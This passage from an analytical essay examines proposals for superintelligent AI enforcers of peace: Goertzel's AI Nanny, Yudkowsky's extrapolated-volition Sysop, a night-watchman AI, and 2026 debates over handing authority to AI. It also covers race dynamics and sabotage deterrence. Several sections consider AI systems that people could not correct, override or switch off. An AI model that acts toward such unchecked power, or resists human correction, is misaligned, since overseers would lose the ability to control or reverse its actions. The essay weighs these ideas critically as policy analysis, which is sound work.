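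In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary enforcer, an "AI Nanny" that would be only somewhat more intelligent than people but would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology, including full superintelligence, until people understood it better, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent successor within 200 years. Goertzel also wanted it to be very reluctant to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. The deadline is an improvement on Hobbes's sovereign, whose power has no time limit. But the Nanny's builders would still have to give it the right aims before the long period of study it was supposed to make possible.

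### Whose values would rule?

An enforcer needs a standard for what counts as harm. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should take its standard from all of humanity rather than from its programmers. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision, but he would choose box B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this informed choice Fred's volition.

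The AI would model every living person and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. The AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve, sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the murder if he were calmer. Killing Steve is therefore not among Fred's extrapolated wishes.

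A strong and clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60 per cent, so this would not be a simple majority vote. If people's future wishes were too hard to predict, the AI would leave the matter open, and if the whole calculation proved too uncertain, it would shut down safely. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Before finishing the paper he made that rule optional, since it might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. The rule may still be the paper's most useful idea for keeping the peace, because people who agree on little else may agree that they do not want a massacre.

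### A design that nobody would fight over

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If its programmers built in their own creed, everyone with a different creed would have a reason to stop them. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what rule they would want an atheist American Jew to follow if he were building the machine. He would ignore an instruction to obey the Qur'an, so they need a rule that could lead even a badly mistaken person to the truth. They settle on extrapolating what everyone would want if they were better informed, because they expect that humanity would then become Muslim. Yudkowsky adopts the same rule, since it is the one he would advise them to follow.

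The agreement depends on each side's confidence that humanity would come to agree with it. Overconfidence on both sides caused a war in the oilfield dispute, but here it helps to prevent one. Suppose two movements want incompatible futures, each worth 100 to its supporters, and each believes there is a 70 per cent chance that better-informed people would agree with it. Letting the AI find out is worth 70 to each. Fighting for control, with an even chance of victory and losses of 10, is worth only 40, so both accept the AI. A small sect that puts its chance of persuading humanity at 10 per cent would still prefer to fight if it had a nearly even chance of winning.

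Yudkowsky concedes much of this. His thought experiment leaves out people who just want to rule the world, and he says he does not know whether the remaining cautious projects would have anything to fight over. Even if a design satisfied everybody, people might still fight over who gets to build it.

### Would better-informed people agree?

People's wishes seem likely to converge somewhat as they learn more, because many quarrels rest on false beliefs. Yudkowsky also points to moral changes such as the end of racial segregation on American buses, which most people now cannot imagine reversing. But information changes only the wishes that depend on it, so two princes who know everything about each other can still both want the throne.

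Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only a fifth of humanity cares much about being good. The other four-fifths might then agree to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or to exclude the decent minority from later decisions. The second argument for the Sysop was that it would prevent this kind of torture. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the design, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong and because it would impose his values on everyone.

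Yudkowsky offers a "Last Judge" as a possible safeguard, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also switch the machine off before the final step, but they could not steer it. Yet Yudkowsky expects even a good future to contain things that would horrify us, as America in 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800. The judge would therefore have to accept some shocking outcomes to allow moral progress, and in doing so might approve a disaster.

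A defender's best answer is that peace does not require people to agree about everything. If nearly all of us, on reflection, would rather compromise than see millions killed, an enforcer could act on that shared preference and leave religion, property and who rules to ordinary politics. It would then rely far less on the theory of extrapolated wishes, and a treaty might work almost as well.

### One enforcer or several?

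Engineers avoid designs in which one fault brings down the whole system, and a Sysop is such a design. Whether several enforcers would be safer depends on how they could affect one another. The table shows the chance of disaster if each enforcer is equally and independently likely to have dangerous aims.

| | Each has a 1% chance of being dangerous | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 1% | 10% |
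| Three, where any one can overpower the others | 3% | 27% |
| Three, where any two can stop the third | 0.03% | 2.8% |

A single superintelligent enforcer is the safest choice if one aggressor is enough to cause disaster, as Yudkowsky feared. Three are much safer than one if any two could restrain the third. But machines trained by similar methods on similar data could share the same fault, and then having three would help very little.

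*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, discusses decentralised ways to reduce such dangers. It begins with James Madison's remark that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be obliged "to control itself". Nothing outside a Sysop could oblige it to control itself. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that power corrupts humans because evolution favoured ancestors who abused it, and that a designed mind need not share this weakness. That may be true, but an enforcer could do terrible harm without being corrupted if its aims were slightly wrong from the start.

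### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky's change of mind shows how risky a permanent rule would be. He once believed that nobody should ever affect another person without consent, but by 2004 he had come to think that a ban on all such contact would destroy a good deal of human nature, including some of the best of it. If somebody had built his earlier belief into an enforcer that nobody could overrule, Yudkowsky might soon have regretted it.

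Yudkowsky drew much the same lesson, complaining that people who propose a few great principles for AI never include a way out in case the principles are wrong. His extrapolating AI is meant to replace itself, or vanish, if that is what people would want. This is a good reply to the objection that an error would be permanent, but it depends on the AI correctly predicting what people would want, which a faulty AI might also get wrong. An off switch controlled by humans would not depend on that prediction, but Yudkowsky thought the programmers must eventually set the AI "irrevocably in motion".

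A compromise would be a mandate that lapses unless several governments renew it every few years. People could then correct mistakes without the machine's agreement, provided it stopped when the mandate ran out. But the old dangers would return whenever a renewal looked doubtful. A state that expected the enforcer to disappear next year would have a reason to prepare for war now, and its neighbours would know this.

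### Self-government and tyranny

Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that it is unclear what democracy would mean if a godlike AI directed civilisation, or when most people would have consented to this. Humans might live comfortably but no longer decide where their society was going.

Constitutions already put some choices beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, and few people feel less free because their neighbours can't own nuclear missiles. An enforcer that removed only such options would leave self-government mostly intact. But citizens can amend a constitution or dismiss a police chief, and they might not be able to change or remove the Sysop. The Sysop would also have to decide what counts as coercion. Police arrest people, governments collect taxes, and parents carry screaming children out of shops. By deciding which of these acts to permit, the Sysop would settle many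 questions that people now argue about in politics.

Critics also fear that enforced peace would protect tyrants by preventing rebellion. This objection is more serious for an enforcer that blocks only mass killing than for one that bans all coercion. The first might stop a civil war against a dictator while letting him imprison his opponents one at a time. A complete ban would disarm his secret police along with the rebels, leaving him with little power.

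A superintelligence that enforced peace might also block a rescue. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia at the end of 1978 brought down the Khmer Rouge, under whom well over a million people had died. An enforcer that prevented such invasions would itself have to stop the Khmer Rouge. Many of the victims died of hunger and overwork, so it would have to treat starving a population as a form of killing. Its defenders can fairly answer that it would have acted in 1975, years before any army did.

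### Blocking only mass killing

The most modest proposals are named after the "night-watchman state", political philosophers' term for a government that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, applies the idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The watchman would be only a first step, so people could put off the hard questions about values until the world was safer.

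A narrow purpose can still require very wide surveillance. Nuclear missiles are few and large, so a superintelligence guarding against their use might need access only to the sites and submarines that hold them. To stop engineered viruses, it would have to watch every suitable laboratory. In the earlier example of ten million people able to make a lethal virus, about one a century would do so. If the superintelligence wrongly identified one innocent person in a million as an attacker each year, it would stop about ten innocent people a year, or a thousand for every real attacker. Those mistakes would do little harm if it only locked a freezer while somebody checked, but they would be intolerable if it killed the people it suspected.

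Limits on killing could also make smaller wars more tempting, because when war does less damage, fewer settlements are better for both sides than fighting. A superintelligence could remove the reason to start a war by stopping any war before either side can win, but its job would then extend well beyond preventing mass killing.

A watchman that guarded only nuclear weapons would be the easiest version to justify, because it would need the least surveillance and human inspectors could do part of the work. But it would not address the danger that most worried Walker, a malevolent amateur with a virus.

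### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The essayist Scott Alexander had just defended a version of the idea. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense, from "handoverism", the view that putting well-aligned AIs in control may serve humans best. He finds handoverism plausible. In one of his versions, the AI acts as a night watchman. In another, which Teslo thinks he prefers, people would satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

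In a lecture, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

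*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported a common view inside Anthropic that superintelligent AI should be given some decision-making power. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

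Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions when lives or safety were at stake. He had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to keep "agency over the future", though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

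Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought people might need to limit how independently AI builds its successors. Castro (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which might be more efficient but would not justify giving up self-determination. Earlier that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

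The two men's stated positions on who should govern are close. Amodei nevertheless accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he complained that they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

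Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks, although Castro notes that he cited essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

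Supporters of a handover often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should let machines drive once statistics show that they drive more safely. The comparison works badly for nuclear war, because cars make millions of trips while nuclear crises are too rare to provide similar statistics. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent under human control and an AI enforcer would cut it to 0.1 per cent. The world would have to go about 330 years without nuclear war before such a record was twenty times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. People would have to decide whether to trust the enforcer long before then, using other evidence.

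Amodei's reply also applies to a Sysop, since he wrote that people should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security". He had come closest to endorsing armed AI in a February interview with CBS, when he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Unlike a Sysop, which would have power over every side in a conflict, such weapons would defend one side.

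## Could the race to build superintelligence start the war it is meant to prevent?

Trying to build a superintelligence to keep the peace could start a war if people who feared the result fought to stop it. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis predicted that such a war would kill billions of people late this century. De Garis, an AI researcher who was then directing a project to build an artificial brain in China, used the word "artilect" for a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human brain. He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects with an almost religious fervour, and Terrans, who would fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out.

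In his scenario, the Terrans have to strike before any artilect exists, because afterwards they would have no chance. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves in advance. In a 1997 account of his ideas, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines and the Terrans chase them.

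The figure of billions comes from a graph of war deaths that runs from the Napoleonic wars (1 million) through the First World War (20 million) to the Second (50 to 100 million), and then continues the trend upwards. Three hand-picked wars are very weak evidence for the size of the next one. De Garis also reports that his audiences usually split about evenly on whether to build artilects, but voting against a machine is very different from killing the people who want it. His point about timing is much better, because the Terrans would have the usual motive for a preventive war.

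### Two reasons to attack

More recent writers expect the fight to be between states, above all the United States and China. A state might attack a rival's project because it fears the project will succeed. The first country to build a superintelligence could perhaps use it to invent weapons that disarmed everyone else, and then keep its lead permanently. It could promise not to, but nobody could enforce the promise, so this is an extreme commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, remark that American assurances of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia.

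A state might also attack because it fears that the project will fail and the builders will lose control of what they have made. That would threaten everybody, including the builders' allies. A promise to share the benefits might calm a state that fears the project will succeed, but it would not address the fear of losing control.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to build superintelligence runs three risks: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of the machine. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third.

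A race to build superintelligence could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces would automate faster, leaving less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might even let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Rivals would also find it harder to judge each other's strength, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computers.

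The third way the race could start a war is through fear that the military balance is about to shift. AI might help a country find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. He may well be right, but a government may still fear a first strike that would in fact fail, and Rendall and colleagues point out that frightened governments are quick to attack.

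A race would also make the third risk worse. It is quicker to build a powerful machine without worrying about safety, and secrecy makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would let the United States win without starting a preventive war and that an American government would use its lead this way.

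### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using rival states' urge to attack as a deterrent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Because every state would expect this, none would make the bid. The sabotage would start with spying and computer attacks and move up to bombing data centres only if milder measures failed.

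States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American computer attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran (with Israel) and North Korea. It suggests that states may threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects by default, whether or not any of them adopts this as a policy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who launched it. AI improves a little at a time, so it is hard to say which improvement should trigger an attack. A rival may not be able to see the work or judge how dangerous it is. Bombing data centres might only delay the work, since engineers can rebuild them and move training elsewhere.

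The threat may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Before launching such an attack on an American AI project, China would have to weigh the risk of American domination against the risk of nuclear war, and it might prefer to risk domination. A RAND researcher raises a more practical objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

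Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on a victim being able to identify its attacker and still retaliate. They argue that MAIM needs neither, because states would threaten to stop a project before it is finished. They also think the leading projects are easy targets, because the data centres are huge and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They propose "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors entirely without human help, as the trigger for intervening. They expect this process to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

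This answer addresses revenge better than it addresses the trigger. AI systems already do a good deal of the work of building AI, as Rendall and colleagues note, and a company could hand over the rest one task at a time. An outsider would struggle to tell when the work no longer needed humans. If the final stage took days or weeks, as David Abecassis of MIRI fears it might, the warning would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. For example, nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

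MAIM's defenders argue more convincingly that many objections to it, such as poor information and sudden breakthroughs, apply to any race for superintelligence, and that a race without agreed warnings would be worse. Still, some versions of MAIM would be much more dangerous than others. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Each government has good reasons to protect its projects from spies and hackers, so the safer forms of sabotage may not stay available for long.

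Some people have proposed force more directly. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international ban on building the most advanced AI, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his view that member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the American government to prepare for possible attacks on Chinese data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). According to the French technology site Developpez.com, Stokes himself called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. A headline on the Chinese news site China.com (2026) called the proposal extremely reckless. Even a plan that nobody intends to use could give the other side a reason to hide its data centres, which would make it harder to reassure anyone about them.

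### Why the race might not lead to war

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make states more or less likely to attack. The final version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible, since a state that already had AGI might expect to win with few losses. It also weakens the hope that the first superintelligence will bring peace, because the most dangerous moment might come just after somebody has built it.

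The main reason to expect restraint is that a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a war would be five times as bad for a state as falling under a rival's domination, and that a strike on the rival's data centres has a 5 per cent chance of starting one. If the strike has an even chance of stopping the project, it is worthwhile only if the state thinks the project is more than 50 per cent likely to lead to domination. If the chance of war is above 10 per cent, the strike is not worthwhile even if the state is certain that the project would lead to domination.

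Few governments are nearly that sure about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them careless about safety but also less likely to start a war over it. They warn that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could quickly change policymakers' minds. The United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan gives the United States and China another reason to fight because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

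A lead may also be too short or too uncertain to be worth a war. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to Constrain Risk*, cites Bostrom's study of six twentieth-century technology races, in which the runner-up was one to sixty months behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, and think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. However, a six-month gap would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a strike harder to justify, but it also allows both sides to think they would win, which does not favour peace.

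It is unclear whether the United States and China are both racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be strange if it were racing China. But China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

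Shared danger gives the two sides a reason to hold back. In the arms treaty game, a side gets 3 if both keep the limit and 5 if it alone breaks it. Suppose breaking the limit means racing for superintelligence, and a race by one or both sides has some chance of a disaster that leaves each side with −10. If that chance is above about 13 per cent, a side that races alone gets less than 3 on average, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does. But if the rival is racing anyway, the disaster may happen whatever this side does, and racing is still the better reply.

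The shared risk therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which trust can be enough. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding such risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. But both governments have to believe in the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who see defeat as unbearable would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of humans losing control, just as some people in the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red".

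An agreement to limit AI may be fairly easy to check, because building advanced AI still takes large numbers of specialised chips. Only a handful of companies make them, so inspectors would know where to start. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work for ever, since better methods will probably let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, because no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of its nuclear weapons.

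Governments can also try to make losing the race less frightening. Some researchers want the United States to show in advance that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if it won. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the country focus on withstanding whatever advanced AI brings, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. A state that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand.

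### Is it safer to hurry?

Some people think the danger of nuclear war is a reason to develop AI faster. They argue that any financial, environmental or political crisis can raise the risk of war between nuclear powers, and that if the risk never falls, it will eventually end in disaster. For a while after the Cold War, trade, education and more open government seemed to be reducing the risk. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and power in China became concentrated in one man. In their view, if ordinary progress is so easily reversed, people need a way to prevent nuclear war that does not depend on it. They think an AGI could supply better policies than any human government and would have no nation to favour. Although nobody knows whether people can align AI with human interests, human groups have already failed to align with one another.

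Advocates of this view also point to the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. A machine that destroyed its makers would survive and probably spread, while a civilisation that destroyed itself with nuclear weapons would disappear. Astronomers see no sign of such machines, so perhaps nuclear war is the more common end. But a friendly superintelligence might also spread, and astronomers see no sign of one either. If life is very rare, that would explain the absence equally well.

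Critics reply that AI is probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that another decade of nuclear risk would be worth accepting for another decade of research on how to control AI. They also see other ways to reduce the nuclear risk, such as better voting systems and governments that use forecasting markets. Rendall and colleagues accept much of the premise behind racing, since they think nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail in the long run, but they still argue against a race. If a race can itself start a nuclear war, hurrying adds to the danger it is meant to remove.

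As with Walker's posthumans, the choice is between a yearly risk and a one-off gamble, except that some yearly risk may remain afterwards. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is *a* now and would be *b* once a superintelligence existed, and that building it carries a one-off risk *r*. The chance of getting through *n* years is

- (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup> if nobody ever builds it
- (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup> if somebody builds it now.

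Building superintelligence now and never building it give the same chance of survival over *n* years when *n* = ln(1 − *r*) ÷ ln[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)], where *a* is the yearly risk now, *b* is the yearly risk afterwards, and *r* is the one-off risk from building it. If we use invented figures of 0.5 per cent for *a*, 0.05 per cent for *b* and 10 per cent for *r*, building it now gives a better chance of survival only over periods longer than about 23 years. Over a century, the chance of survival is 86 per cent if somebody builds it now and 61 per cent if nobody ever does.

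That seems to favour hurrying, but waiting may be better still, as it could be for Walker's gamble. If people wait *w* years and the one-off risk falls to *s*, waiting gives a better chance of long-run survival when

1 − *s* > (1 − *r*) × [(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)]<sup>*w*</sup>.

For a wait of ten years, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.046, or about 0.942. Waiting is therefore better if it cuts the one-off risk to below roughly 6 per cent. The table varies the invented figures one at a time.

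| Figure changed | Building now pays off after | A ten-year wait is better if it cuts the one-off risk below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 5.8% |
| Yearly risk now is 1% | 11 years | 1.0% |
| Yearly risk now is 0.1% | 211 years | 9.5% |
| One-off risk is 2% | 4.5 years | no cut is enough |
| One-off risk is 50% | 154 years | 48% |
| Yearly risk afterwards is 0.25% | 42 years | 7.7% |

The answer depends most on the present yearly risk and the one-off risk. It depends less on the later yearly risk, as long as that is well below the present one. It also depends on how much safer ten years of research would make the machine, which is probably the hardest figure to guess.

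If hurrying also brings a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic war over the project, the total one-off risk rises to 14.5 per cent, and building superintelligence now brings a net benefit only after 35 years. A ten-year wait that removed the risk of that war would then be worthwhile even without any progress on safety. But one country cannot choose this option by itself, because its rivals may keep building.

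Real estimates of these figures differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that a disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 4 per cent for a disaster caused by nuclear weapons and about 2 per cent for one caused by AI. Nuclear specialists gave 8 per cent for nuclear weapons, and AI specialists gave 12 per cent for AI. Spread evenly over the years, the two nuclear estimates come to about 0.05 and 0.1 per cent a year.

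If a superintelligence would remove the nuclear risk completely, and the AI forecasts are the one-off risk of building it, the nuclear risk avoided by building it now would match the risk of building it after about 41 years on the superforecasters' figures and 120 years on the specialists'. The true periods would be longer, because the AI forecasts include the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence this century. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and if only extinction counts, the period is roughly four centuries for each.

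The forecasts are now four years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Other estimates of the one-off risk are higher. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With a one-off risk of 99 per cent and the other invented figures unchanged, the benefit of building it now would take about a thousand years to outweigh the risk.
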